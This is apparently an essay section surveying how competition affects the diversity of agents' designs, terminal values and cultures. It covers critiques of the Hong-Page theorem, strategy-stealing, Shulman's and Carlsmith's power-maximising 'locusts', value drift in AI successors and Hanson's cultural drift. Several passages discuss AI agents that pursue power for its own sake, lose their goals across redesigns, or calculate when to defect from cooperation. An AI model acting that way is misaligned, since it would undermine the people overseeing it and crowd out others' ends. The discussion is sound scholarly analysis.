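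Thompson also reran the simulation and got the same basic result, but argued that randomness was responsible. Teams with the highest possible diversity on Hong and Page's own measure did worse than the median random team. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, traced this to the measure. It compares two lists position by position, so 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 count as completely different although they contain the same steps. When Grim and colleagues chose teams to cover as many different step lengths as possible, they clearly beat the random ones. This is good evidence that variety was responsible for the result, and that a poor measure of design diversity can hide its effect.

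Grim and colleagues confirmed the original result on 1,000 random landscapes, where the random team won 97.6% of the time. But an agent that did well on one of these landscapes was no more likely to do well on the next, so the "best" agents were mostly lucky. When they made the landscapes smoother, by giving nearby positions similar values, ability began to carry over from one landscape to another. Beyond a modest degree of smoothness, teams of the best agents won by a small margin. Random teams won again when agents could choose from a wider range of step lengths.

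Critics have not accepted that these replies save the theorem. Page answered the counterexample by saying that it violates a condition in his book, that for any solution short of the best, some agents can find one of higher value. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, objects that the book does not state the condition in that form. Romaniega also proves a rival theorem in which agents can disagree and block one another, and a more able but less diverse group wins. This shows how much the result depends on the choice of assumptions, though he doesn't claim that his theorem describes society either.

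*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, another replication, concludes that the models give no reliable evidence about when diversity beats ability. Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, argues that critics were still wrong to dismiss the theorem as irrelevant to real democracies. The safest conclusion is Mayo-Wilson's, that it is not a conceptual truth that the best team consists of the best individuals. Design variety can improve a search, but how much it helps depends on the problem and on which tools the agents already have.

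### Different machines, same goal

Every agent in Hong and Page's model has the same goal, which is to find high values on the same circle. If step lengths can be up to 20, the agents can use 6,840 different heuristics. If these heuristics are equally common and we treat them as having nothing in common, the effective number of designs is 6,840, while the effective number of goals is 1.

We can also keep the design and change the goal. If we replace each value v on the circle with 100 − v, the agent with steps 1, 4 and 11 follows the same procedure but seeks out the positions it used to avoid. Design does place some limits on goals. A thermostat, for example, is too simple to pursue justice. But an agent flexible enough to pursue many goals could be given any of them, and someone who knew only its architecture could not tell which goal it had.

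We can infer little about agents' *terminal* values even when they share a value function, since that function may rate only a means to their ends. A charity and an arms dealer might both want a more efficient petrol engine, which is Hong and Page's example of a problem.

However, the relay may stop working if agents disagree about which solutions are better. One agent moves the team from x to y because it prefers y, another moves it back because it prefers x, and the search never ends. According to *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity*, models of collective search in science usually avoid this problem by assuming that scientists with the same evidence agree on the value of each approach. The relay also requires each agent to hand its best solution to the next, which rival powers may refuse to do even when they want the same thing.

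## Diversity of terminal values

A charity and an arms dealer that both want a more efficient engine agree about means but disagree about ends. Page distinguishes *fundamental preferences*, which are about outcomes, from *instrumental preferences*, which are about how to bring outcomes about. Two ministers who both want fewer road deaths may disagree about speed cameras but still share that fundamental preference. Page advises firms to hire people with different tools, but warns that someone who brings the fundamental preferences of an identity group to work may lose track of the organisation's goals.

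A fundamental preference need not be a terminal value. One of the ministers may want fewer deaths only in order to win the next election, and an outsider can rarely trace someone's reasons back to the final one.

### Working out what agents want

An observer sees what agents do, which depends on their beliefs as well as their ends. A captain who sails north may be hunting whales, or may want to go home and believe that ice has closed the southern route. In standard decision theory, an agent takes the action a that has the highest value of

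Σ P(o | a) U(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability the agent gives to outcome o if it takes action a, and U(o) is how much it wants that outcome. The observer knows only the action and has to infer both P and U, but many pairs of P and U fit the same choice.

Even an observer who knew the agents' beliefs could not always infer their terminal values from their actions, which is why Carlsmith's utilitarian and paperclip maximiser look alike while they compete. Suppose two fleets have the same information, but one will turn each unit of wealth into five gardens and the other will turn it into forty monuments, and each wants to build as many as possible. Their U values differ only by a constant positive factor, which doesn't affect which action scores highest, so the fleets will make the same decisions about every cargo, loan and war until they start to build.

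Some differences do show up earlier. If the fleets can choose between 50 islands for certain and a 60% chance of 100, both will gamble, because 60 expected islands are better than 50. A fleet whose satisfaction grows with the square root of its territory would refuse, since √50 is about 7.1 and 0.6 × √100 is 6. But this choice only shows how quickly the fleet's appetite for territory falls off, not what it wants the territory for.

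It can also be unclear whose ends to count. Carlsmith distinguishes labour, the values that direct it, and the thing valued. When parents hire a security guard, the guard supplies the labour, the parents' values direct it, and the children are what the parents value. The guard watches over the children because the parents love them, not because the guard does. If machines do most of the work in the future, we will learn little about the variety of ends by watching individual workers.

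An observer could count agents' terminal values using what the agents say they want, what they choose while competing, or what they do with their resources once competition eases. These three kinds of evidence can give different counts. Suppose four colonies are racing to settle a group of islands. All four promise gardens because settlers like them. Three live by trade, and the fourth, which has no harbour, lives by farming. Then the islands run out, the colonies find they cannot harm each other, and each is free to spend its wealth.

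| Colony | What it says it wants | During the race | After the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Gardens | Trades | Plants gardens |
| Second | Gardens | Farms | Plants gardens |
| Third | Gardens | Trades | Builds monuments |
| Fourth | Gardens | Trades | Builds more ships |
| Effective number of types (q = 2) | 1 | 1.6 | 2.7 |

Grouping the colonies by their behaviour during the race gives too low a count of their terminal values, and the groups are also wrong. The two colonies that want gardens end up in different groups, one of them with the monument builders and the ship builders.

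Statements are the easiest evidence to collect, and surveys that compare nations use them, but agents have reasons to say what their allies want to hear. Choices under competition are harder to fake because mistakes set an agent back, though they mostly reveal means rather than ends. Spending after the race is the best evidence of the three, but a colony that expects the race to start again will keep saving, whatever it ultimately wants. Colonies that lost everything have nothing to spend, so their spending can't show what their ends were.

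A period of plenty may also change what agents want. In *The past and future of good and evil*, Hanson suggests that weak selection among cultures over the last few centuries has let people drift back towards the habits and attitudes of foragers. He adds that wealth, health and peace have made people unusually willing and able to indulge such moral preferences. If people have only become more able to do so, easier times have revealed ends they already had, but if they have also become more willing, the ends themselves may have changed. Spending records would look much the same in both cases.

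### Copying the winner's strategy

If two fleets with different final goals behave identically until they start to build, competition cannot favour either of them. This is the idea behind the *strategy-stealing assumption*, which holds that agents with good values can copy any competitor's strategy and so suffer no inherent disadvantage. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) applied it to competition with AI systems.

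The name "strategy-stealing" comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, where an extra move can never hurt. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could then make any opening move, pretend it had not happened, and follow the same strategy. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy. The proof works because both players have the same moves available and neither gives up more than the other to make them. Competing agents with different values have to meet a similar condition. Each must be able to do what the other does without giving up more than the other to do it.

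Where the condition holds, shares stay roughly constant. Agents who want gardens and start with 70% of all resources would finish with about 70%. This only partly supports the hope that competition will protect diversity. Competition would neither reduce nor raise the effective number of terminal values, so a world that started out nearly uniform would stay that way. If nothing else changed agents' terminal values, the future would be value-locked even though it contained many powers.

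### Eudaimonians and Locusts

In 2012, Carl Shulman considered an extreme case in which two neighbouring advanced civilisations begin to colonise an otherwise empty reachable universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians like to turn star systems into large numbers of people with rich and happy lives. The Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible, and they produce much less welfare, or even negative welfare. Shulman argues that their focus on expansion gives the Locusts almost no advantage, because the Eudaimonians can also expand at close to the maximum speed until they reach the most distant galaxies available, and only then start producing welfare.

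The argument depends on a deferred goal adding very little to a probe's mass. Both civilisations would spread by means of self-replicating probes, machines that fly to a new star or galaxy, build more probes there and send them on. Every probe has to carry an artificial intelligence, astronomical data for navigation and a library of technology, perhaps many exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). An instruction to produce welfare later might add a billionth to that data, and could be as simple as an order to obey further messages that travel behind the frontier. Since engines, fuel, shielding and factories could weigh far more than the data, Shulman suggests that the extra payload might slow travel by only about a trillionth. In the time the Locusts travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would travel 9,999,999,999.99 light-years. Light crosses that gap in less than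 four days, and chance differences in the spacing of stars or the number of meteorite impacts would matter far more.

Because the universe is expanding, a speed advantage of a trillionth would not be decisive. More distant galaxies recede faster, so Shulman puts the limit of what anyone can reach at a small number of billions of light-years. If the two civilisations started 10 light-years apart, the Locusts would gain only a thousandth of those 10 light-years on their rivals after travelling 10 billion. Without the limit, they would gain another 10 light-years after travelling 10 trillion, and given long enough they could surround their rivals.

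Shulman also has to rule out mutation. If a few Eudaimonian probes lost the instruction to stop and went on expanding, their descendants might take over the frontier. But computers can compare several copies of a file and use error-correcting codes, which makes substantial changes to a stored goal many orders of magnitude rarer than errors in animal reproduction.

The remaining danger is that racing colonists might waste the resources of space, which Hanson calls the "cosmic commons", for tiny gains in speed. For instance, they might take whole solar systems apart to build rockets with almost no chance of catching up with the frontier. Shulman expects the Eudaimonians to join in at first, wherever they gain more from burning a system than they lose. As the reachable universe fills up, they would have less to gain and so would burn less, and they would have no reason to burn the last systems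 they settled. If the two sides split the universe evenly and wasted nothing, the result could be half as good as a Eudaimonian monopoly.

Hanson replied that this can work for a civilisation that controls a large part of the original frontier. It would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else, and wait to use each place until it was too far behind the frontier to affect the race. He added that this takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Patience may be easier to program into a probe than to find in a person, but the probes' builders, human or not, must first agree to include the instruction and be patient themselves in the years before launch.

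### Ends that lose nothing by burning

Carlsmith's case against the strategy-stealing assumption starts from the same race. His power-maximisers, the "locusts" of his talk, might burn each galaxy they arrive in as fast as they can to reach the next one 1% faster. Others might not copy them. Suppose that burning one galaxy wins, on average, three-tenths of another. Eudaimonians and paperclip maximisers would both count that as a net loss of seven-tenths of a galaxy. Agents who care only about spreading would count it as a gain of three-tenths, because they had no other use for the galaxy they burned.

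The Eudaimonians could copy this strategy, but each time they did, they would destroy more of what they were competing for. How far the power-maximisers would pull ahead depends on how much speed they gain from the burning. Shulman expects the gains to shrink as space fills up. Carlsmith, who says he is no expert on the physics, concludes that the assumption may well be false in important ways.

Other differences between ends could affect competition long before anyone reaches another galaxy. An agent that refuses to lie, cheat or steal has fewer options than one that will do all three. Agents may also object to some strategies in themselves. If the most productive economy depended on suffering or tyranny, adopting it would violate the values of agents who cared about suffering, but not those of a paperclip maximiser. Liberal societies have competed well for about a century, but Carlsmith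 thinks this is too small a sample of the political strategies that might exist. Agents who want to keep fragile biological humans safe have something to defend that their rivals lack. People may be easier to persuade of some values than others. An agent that never checks whether its expansion causes suffering can also move faster than one that does, even if it would object to what it found.

Terminal values can also change under competitive pressure. An agent that spends a very long time gathering power as a means to other ends may come to want power for its own sake. If this new desire leads it to gather more power, selection will favour the change, so power-maximising values could spread even though nobody set out to create them.

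Other means can turn into ends as well. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge describes human values as shortcuts that stand in for the strategic calculations behind cooperation. A person who believes stealing is wrong does not have to work out each time whether a theft would benefit them. This gives some hope that competition could produce kindness as an end in itself, but only while these calculations take too much computing power to do every time. Millidge grants that AI systems with enough of it might always calculate the best moment to cooperate or defect, in which case cooperation would remain a means, however common it was.

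A commenter on the talk objects that evolution could have solved the same problems with drives as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's. That would be good for diversity, because if many sets of terminal values support cooperation equally well, selection for cooperation would not favor one over another, just as selection for a certain jaw movement does not determine the jaw's shape.

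Carlsmith admits that choosing the rival himself makes his case easier. To refute the claim that no possible value system has an advantage over good ones, he needs only one counterexample, which real competition may never produce. A questioner at the talk pointed out that cruel agents may also be handicapped by taboos and dependants. Which side has the advantage matters a good deal to someone who wants good values to win, but much less for diversity, because a lasting advantage for any end, kind or cruel, eventually reduces the effective number of terminal values.

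### What agreements can and cannot fix

Carlsmith distinguishes this from races that harm every participant. Suppose two civilisations will have 50 galaxies each if both hold back, and 30 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 60 and the other gets 20. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 30. An enforceable agreement would give both of them 50. It would work just as well between Eudaimonians and paperclip maximisers as between two groups of Eudaimonians, because all of them want galaxies left over. Arms races have the same structure, and Carlsmith is optimistic that better technology will help agents make commitments that hold.

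An agent that values burning galaxies for its own sake gains nothing from an agreement to stop. It might still accept a border if war would slow its growth even more, but no agreement would make it prefer restraint. The usual proposal is therefore to prevent such agents from arising or from growing strong enough to matter, perhaps by banning their creation or by limiting colonisation, reproduction and military power. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would need a good deal of this, but he finds it frightening because a power able to enforce such rules could bring stagnation or totalitarian rule. If he is right that such restrictions are needed, unrestricted competition would not keep terminal values diverse, and a multipolar world would have to exclude one class of ends to leave room for the others.

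### Copying a goal and designing a successor

Error-correcting codes can preserve a file, but to keep up with its rivals an agent may have to build successors that think in new ways. A forum essay about whether competition will go on shaping values argues that strategy-stealing fails here, because patient agents can copy a more competitive rival only if they can ensure, without spending extra time or resources, that their later selves and successors will share their ends. Agents who would be content to see almost any successor in power can skip the checks, so they can try new designs sooner and send out copies with less worry about what the copies might do. The essay compares them to reckless countries whose colonies broke away but became very influential, so that the parent country still shaped the world.

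Selection also limits this recklessness, because agents who take more care to build successors like themselves will have more such successors. According to the essay, selection will probably settle on an intermediate degree of fidelity that depends on circumstances, and there is at least a 30% chance that competition will continue to shape values indefinitely.

Even a well-designed machine that keeps its goal in a separate component could end up pursuing something different when everything around that component is upgraded, because the meaning of a stored goal depends on the rest of the mind. If a new model draws the boundaries of "person" differently, the old instruction to protect persons will lead the machine to protect different things, even though the instruction itself is unchanged.

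Continued selection would not necessarily drive everyone to the same ends. Which values succeed depends on what other agents are doing, so there may be several stable outcomes, and which one occurs can depend on history. Living things still carry traits inherited hundreds of millions of years ago, despite fierce competition ever since. The essay also argues that a rigid devotion to paperclips would be a handicap, because a paperclip maximiser would have to check every new successor carefully.

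Distance could make terminal values more diverse without any competition. Millidge points out that a probe in a galaxy billions of light-years away could exchange only a few thoughts with its makers over billions of years, and would mostly act alone. If the makers expected its values to diverge from theirs, they might not send it. The rate of divergence would therefore limit the size of any region with coherent values, and beyond that limit values would differ greatly. This is one of the few ways a spreading civilisation might gain terminal values. But the cause is isolation and imperfect copying, so a singleton that was careless about preserving its values would get the same result.

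### Defence, time and fidelity

Much of the disagreement between Shulman and his critics is about three assumptions, and the one about defence is the most uncertain. A plan to expand first and spend later fails if the time to spend never arrives. For example, one of two neighbours with equal incomes might spend 90% of its income on attack. If defence costs a tenth as much as attack, the other can protect itself with 9% of its income and spend 91% on what it wants. If defence costs as much as attack, it has 10% left. If defence costs more than about 1.1 times as much as attack, it loses even if it spends its whole income on defence.

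Distance favours the defender, since an attacker has to carry everything across space while the defender has a whole star system's resources at hand. But the most efficient structures in space might be enormous and unable to dodge, which would make them easy targets. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence has the advantage at about 80%. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are about wars that nobody has fought, and it is hard to see what evidence could support a precise figure.

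The longer a contest lasts, the smaller the handicap agents can bear. If caring for dependants reduces a group's growth by 0.1 percentage points a year, and it starts level with its rival, it has about 47.5% of their combined total after a century but less than 0.01% after 10,000 years. Shulman's cosmic horizon keeps the race for empty space short enough that a handicap of a trillionth does not have time to add up. It sets no such limit on wars, trade or persuasion among neighbours who have already settled, so his conclusion also requires that defence take few resources.

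Suppose a lineage of probes copies itself 1,000 times in a row on its way to the farthest galaxies. If each copying has a one-in-a-million chance of altering the probes' goal, 99.9% of lineages will arrive with it intact. If the chance is one in a thousand, only about 37% will. Error correction should make the error rate for plain copying much lower than either figure, but nobody knows how often redesigning a mind would change its goal. Selection would also make some errors more common than others at the frontier, because a probe that lost its instruction to stop expanding would leave more descendants there than one that lost the ability to expand.

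Shulman's assumptions suit an intergalactic race much better than they suit rival powers on one planet. Probes can keep the same design for a long time, they rarely meet, and the race has a natural end. On a planet, rivals can easily attack or persuade each other, and those who refuse to adopt better designs fall behind. Even if Shulman is right about what happens after launch, his argument shows only that the mix of terminal values present at launch would survive, and competition may already have narrowed that mix.

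### Agents with no single end

So far we have assumed that each agent has an end that an observer could in principle write down. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, denies that evolved agents have such an end. Natural selection has equipped organisms with what Donald Campbell called *vicarious selectors*, internal mechanisms that reject a bad action before it does harm. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. Evolution has added many such selectors, which respond to different situations and often conflict. A hungry person eats without restraint, then remembers wanting to lose weight once less hungry. On this account, no part of the organism adds everything up into a single score U, and the inconsistency is useful because each selector keeps the others from going to extremes.

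Heylighen also argues that an agent devoted to one goal could not cope with the real world, because it would have too many possibilities to examine. Even chess, with about 30 possible moves per turn and 60 turns, allows about 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences. This is a good objection to a paperclip maximiser that works out every consequence, but it is less convincing as an objection to single ends. A chess program is built only to win, and it uses rules of thumb to decide which moves to examine. A power-maximiser could likewise have thousands of rules of thumb that all serve one end.

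Heylighen holds that today's language models have preferences acquired from training but no drive of their own, and that they take their goals from their users. If so, a count of terminal values should include the users but not the models, much as we counted the parents but not the guard.

For people and other evolved agents, the objection means we have to measure which ends each agent pursues in which situations, and how much it gives up for them, instead of assigning each agent a single end. One observation per agent can't show this. In one world of 100 agents, ten agents might pursue each of ten ends all the time, while in another, every agent divides its time equally among all ten. A single snapshot could look the same in both, although the first world has ten kinds of agent and the second has one. Only repeated observation of the same agents, in danger and safety, scarcity and plenty,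 would tell the two worlds apart. The period after competition eases also loses its special status, because it is one more situation that makes some selectors more active and others less.

Profiles also show a loss that counting agents would not. Suppose that all 100 agents in the second world start by dividing their resources equally among the ten ends, one of which is power. Under competition, each gradually shifts to spending 91% on power and 1% on each of the other nine. All the agents survive, still pursue all ten ends, and are exactly as similar to one another as before, but the effective number of ends, weighted by resources at q = 2, has fallen from 10 to about 1.2.

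## Diversity of cultures

Unlike a terminal value, which belongs to an agent, a culture belongs to a group. Much of it consists of norms, which are rules that people follow partly because others expect them to. Someone can follow a norm without caring about it for its own sake. Suppose every shop in a port closes on Sundays. One owner believes God commands it, another enjoys the rest, and a third would like to open but knows that offending the neighbours would lose more business than Sunday trade would bring in. The rule could survive even if every owner were like the third, since nobody would gain by breaking it alone.

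The boundaries between cultures are a matter of degree. *Defending Deaf Culture* (Sparrow, 2005) places groups on a scale from interest groups through subcultures to ethnic and national cultures, based on features such as language, shared history, art and institutions. On this scale, Deaf people who use sign languages come close to an ethnic group. (Writers capitalise "Deaf" when they mean the cultural identity.) They have their own schools, clubs and sporting competitions, and their languages have their own vocabularies and grammars. Most data on cultural diversity compare nations, and a list of nations would leave out Deaf people as a cultural group.

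### Measuring the distance between cultures

In 2020, Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues proposed the *cultural fixation index*, which adapts a measure from genetics. As Schimmelpfennig and colleagues explain, the genetic index compares how common gene variants are in different subpopulations with how common they would be if the whole population mated at random. The cultural index makes the same comparison for learned traits, with learning in place of mating.

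The result is the share of all variation that lies between groups. It is 0 if every group has the same mixture of answers, and 1 if each group is unanimous and the groups disagree. For a yes-or-no question and two groups of equal size, it is

(p₁ − p₂)² / 4p̄(1 − p̄)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group that answer yes, and p̄ is their average. If 80% of one group and 20% of the other think children should learn obedience, the index is 0.36. If the shares are 60% and 40%, the index is 0.04, and the other 96% of the variation is disagreement among people in the same group. The index also rises when groups agree more internally. A gap of ten percentage points gives 0.01 when the shares are 55% and 45%, but about 0.05 when they are 10% and 0%.

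*Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* reports that Muthukrishna and colleagues calculated the index of cultural distance from the 2005 and 2010 waves of the World Values Survey, which puts the same questions to people in many countries. Researchers often report a country's distance from the United States. *The “WEIRDEST” Organizations in the World?* uses this measure to judge how varied the samples in organisational research are. The index also seems to predict behaviour. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues cite a study of four herding peoples in Kenya, in which groups cooperated less when the cultural distance between them was greater.

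Two cultures can have a low index and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose that people in two countries answer a hundred unrelated questions, and that on each question 60% of one country and 40% of the other say yes. The index is 0.04. But if we guess that anyone with more than fifty yeses comes from the first country, we will be right about 98% of the time, because the small differences add up. *Machine Learning Culture* uses this idea to build a rival measure, in which two cultures are further apart the more accurately a program can tell their members apart. Its programs separated Americans from people in 59 other countries with an average accuracy of 95.5%. The resulting distances from the United States have a correlation of 0.76 with the fixation index, and those from China 0.63. These correlations are high enough to suggest that both measures detect something real, but not to establish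 how close any particular pair of countries is. By the accuracy measure, Spain and Sweden are among the countries closest to China.

### Are national values moving apart?

Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, used the same survey to find out whether national cultures are becoming more alike. Their data cover 406,185 people in the 76 countries that took part more than once between 1981 and 2022, and 40 questions that appeared in all seven waves. They scaled every answer from 0 to 1, averaged each country's answers to each question, and used the standard deviation of those averages to measure how spread out the countries are.

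Countries moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions. The typical change was small, about 0.004 per wave, but a few were much larger. From the first wave to the last, the spread of national views grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% on prostitution, 61% on euthanasia and 42% on the importance of obedience in children. The share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% in the country's first survey to 18% in its latest, while the share of Pakistanis rose from 32% to 49%.

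To check whether the divergence arose only because later waves added more unusual countries, Jackson and Medvedev looked at 33 countries that supplied data in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. These countries were further from the world median in both later decades than in the 1990s, but the 2000s and 2010s did not differ significantly. The divergence therefore looks real, though it seems to have slowed.

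Most of the divergence in values comes from a widening gap between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. Neighbouring countries, meanwhile, have become more alike. The standardised effect of geographical closeness on similarity of values rose from 0.17 in the second survey wave to 0.35 in the seventh. The calculation included only 11 countries for the first wave, too few for a firm estimate.

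The spread of countries' scores can grow even as the number of distinct positions falls. Suppose ten countries score 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 on some question, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.29. If five move to 0.1 and the other five to 0.9, the standard deviation rises to 0.4, although only two positions remain. Nothing so extreme has happened in the survey, but a world settling into a few regional blocs could look increasingly diverse by this measure.

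Countries' values can also diverge while changing in the same direction. *Cultures and Persons* describes an analysis by the political scientist Christian Welzel in which values that favour personal freedom rose in almost every nation, fastest in knowledge economies and slowest in traditional ones. The gap could close later if the slower countries are on the same path. But Jackson and Medvedev found that, in Asia and Africa as a whole, answers changed little on the seven questions where countries diverged most, and growing richer does not have the same effect everywhere. Income per person roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020. Acceptance of homosexuality rose in both places, but the gap in acceptance between them grew by half.

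This is only limited evidence that a world of many powers keeps its cultures different. Jackson and Medvedev suggest that competition for resources may have hardened a Western identity built around individual autonomy, and that growing power may have led other countries to reaffirm their own traditions. They tested neither idea, and their data cover only four decades. The answers also record what people approve of, which may be a norm they have picked up rather than something they ultimately want.

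### Variety inside societies, and variety on display

In *Creative Destruction* (2002), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that trade tends to make each society more varied internally but makes societies more alike, as in the earlier example of ten powers that exchanged members. He may be right about food and music, but Jackson and Medvedev found no such pattern in values, including views on divorce. Differences between countries grew, while disagreement within countries rose in some and fell in others. Countries whose citizens agree more with one another also tend to be further from the world median, whether the consensus is permissive, as in Sweden, or quite different, as in Ghana.

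Societies may display their differences through a shared format. The anthropologist Richard Wilk studied beauty pageants in Belize in the 1990s. Belizeans used the contests to show what was distinctive about their country and its ethnic groups, but the international form of the pageant favoured differences that could be shown on a stage, such as costume and dance. Wilk called this a structure of common difference. Such formats make some kinds of variety visible and hide others, so a count of national costumes may reflect the contest more than how people live.

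In a 1997 essay, the literary theorist Stanley Fish draws a related contrast between "boutique" and "strong" multiculturalism. A boutique multiculturalist enjoys other cultures' restaurants, festivals and dress, but withdraws approval once a culture acts on a central commitment that outsiders find offensive. A strong multiculturalist tries to respect the central commitments too, but this becomes difficult when one of them is intolerance of other cultures. Fish doubts that anyone can hold the strong position consistently.

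Robin Hanson, an economist who fears central control of values, draws a similar distinction in an interview with Ivan, *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*. He says that people who say they like multiculturalism point to foods, clothing, holidays, myths and interior decoration. For him, deep differences are those that affect which groups grow or shrink. Fans of Harry Potter and fans of *The Lord of the Rings* live much the same lives, so their disagreement is shallow, but it would become deep if all the Harry Potter fans stopped having children. Fish and Hanson therefore mean different things by depth. A belief about the afterlife can be central to a people without affecting their numbers, while a habit of marrying late can shrink a population even if nobody is devoted to it.

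### Cultural drift

Hanson argues in the interview and in his post *Our Big Oops* that humanity has lost most of its deep variety, and that this is dangerous. His argument starts from biology. Some traits can vary among members of a species, and selection among individuals improves them. Others, such as those that allow two members to mate, have to be the same throughout the species, so they can improve only when some species outlast others. Cultures have features of both kinds. One person can try out a new tool, but cannot alone change what a society accepts as a marriage. Features that individuals cannot vary improve only through selection among whole cultures, which requires many cultures, strong pressure on them, and slow change in both the cultures and their surroundings.

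Hanson believes that all of these conditions have worsened since 1700.

| | Around 1700 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cultures | Hundreds of thousands, of about 1,000 people each | Between one and ten, depending on how we count |
| What removes a failing culture | War, famine and disease, after which neighbours take over | Mainly low birth rates, over centuries |
| Time for the world to double (population then, economy now) | About 1,000 years | Less than 20 years |
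| Attitude to changing customs | Most people try to keep them | Activists and youth movements try to change them |

On this account, nation-building reduced the peasant cultures to one or two hundred national ones, and in the last century the world's elites merged into a single "monoculture". If this culture drifts towards customs that cannot sustain it, no neighbouring culture will be left to replace it. Hanson sees falling fertility as the clearest sign of such drift. He projects that population, and then innovation, will decline until small religious groups with many children take over, as Christians took over the Roman Empire. The Amish number about 400,000 and double roughly every 20 years, a rate at which they would reach eight billion in a little under 300 years. This assumes that their birth rate stays the same, few members leave, and nothing else important changes.

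He finds no attractive remedy. More poverty, war and disease would strengthen selection but do obvious harm. Dividing the world into many small, insular groups would restore variety, but would be hard to enforce and would slow innovation. *Libertarianism as deep multiculturalism* contrasts shallow multiculturalism, which celebrates clothes, music and accents, with a deep kind that would also let groups live by different basic norms. A state that imposes one law on marriage, schooling and medicine largely prevents the deep kind.

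### How good is the argument?

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, an outside reconstruction, begins with the claim that selection among whole cultures matters more than change within them, and much of the argument depends on it. Hanson's evidence is that more of today's life descends from fragmented habitats, such as reefs and rainforests, than from large open ones, and that industries with many small firms innovate more than industries with a few big ones. When Ivan asked how big the effect in biology was, Hanson said it was substantial but that he would have to go back to the papers. Another weakness is that species have much clearer boundaries than cultures do. Ivan observed that the finance departments of two companies may share more culture with each other than with the engineers in their own companies. Hanson replied that the relevant scale differs from one behaviour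 to another, and that he worries about the behaviours, mostly legal and moral, that everyone must share.

Divorce, abortion and the obedience of children are among the survey questions on which countries have moved furthest apart. They concern family life, which Hanson counts as deep, so the divergence bears directly on his "monoculture". He could answer that the survey covers whole populations while he is talking about elites, and that two or three blocs are still very few compared with hundreds of thousands of villages. Both replies are fair, but his case then depends on elites having much more influence over family life than the divergence in public opinion suggests.

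Critics also question whether birth rates are the main form of selection left. Ideas spread between people, so a custom can die out while the people who practised it live on, as happened when slavery lost its respectability. If people abandon customs that visibly fail, correction could take years instead of centuries. Elites have also been uniform before, as in Catholic Europe, which had a fairly homogeneous one until the Reformation broke it up.

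Selection among cultures needs variety but also reduces it. Suppose there are 100,000 cultures, and in each generation 1% of them fail and their neighbours absorb them. If no new cultures form, about 4,900 remain after 300 generations, and about four after 1,000. Something else must have kept supplying differences, most likely isolation and small errors in copying, which are themselves a form of drift. Hanson blames drift for today's trouble, but without it selection among villages would have had no differences to act on. *Cultural Evolution*, a theory from economics, also places the starting point outside competition. It holds that migrations and economic upheavals left people with inherited customs that did not suit their new conditions, and that learning and selection then acted on the mismatch.

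Competition may even have helped to end the isolation. Hanson says that governments forced a common language, common measures and shared working practices on their peasants. He does not attribute this to rivalry with other states, but a state that expects a war would benefit from conscripts who understand the same orders. He does say that liberal ways of life probably spread because the most successful societies were liberal and everyone else feared being left behind. If so, competition made societies more alike by leading them to copy the winners, and the same kind of copying can reduce the variety of designs.

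Selection among cultures also favours whatever lasts and spreads, which need not be good. Hanson admits this, describing the Amish and the Haredim, a strictly observant Jewish community, as good and reliable people whose cultures do not value what he values most, open intellectual inquiry. He argues that a culture that dies out cannot achieve anything else, so people should choose the few things they care about most and attach them to a way of life that will survive. This is a reason to want survival, but it does not show that the customs that survive a contest among many cultures would be better than those of one culture that lasted by other means.

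### Groups with strong boundaries

The model in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) shows how competition between groups could protect variety that competition between individuals destroys. It simulates people who learn a skill by copying the most skilled person they can find. Most copies are worse than the original, but by chance a few are better, and the next generation learns from those. Generative AI reduces the average error and makes the results more alike. People who use it as a *complement* take its advice but do the work themselves. Those who use it as a *substitute* let it produce most of the work, which further reduces both the errors and the variety.

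In the model, copying someone with skill z gives a result drawn from a bell-like curve with a long upper tail. Its peak is at z − α, where α is the typical learning error, and its width depends on β. The average learner then ends up at about z − α + 0.58β, while the best of N learners reaches, on average,

z − α + β(0.58 + ln N)

Variety (β) therefore matters far more for the best learner than for the average one. Suppose 1,000 people start with α = 5 and β = 1. In one comparison by Zhong and colleagues, complements cut the error by 20% and the spread by 5%, while substitutes cut both by half.

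| Use of AI | Average learner, relative to the person copied | Best of 1,000 learners, relative to the person copied |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4.4 | +2.5 |
| Complement | −3.5 | +3.1 |
| Substitute | −2.2 | +1.2 |

An individual does best, on average, by letting AI do the work, but a group in which everyone does so improves more slowly. In the simulations, groups that used AI as a substitute for their own work led at first, but groups that used it as a complement overtook them after 18 generations. When everyone mixes freely, people copy the AI habits of whoever is currently doing better, and substitution becomes the norm.

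Zhong and colleagues then divided 1,000 agents into three groups. One began without AI, one with 10% of its members using it as a complement, and one with 10% using it as a substitute. In a single run where agents had an 85% chance of learning AI habits from their own group and a 15% chance of learning them from the population at large, the complement slowly spread to all three groups. When they repeated the simulation 100 times for different boundary strengths, with other settings for the AI, the complement spread through the population only if the chance of learning within the group was above about 90%.

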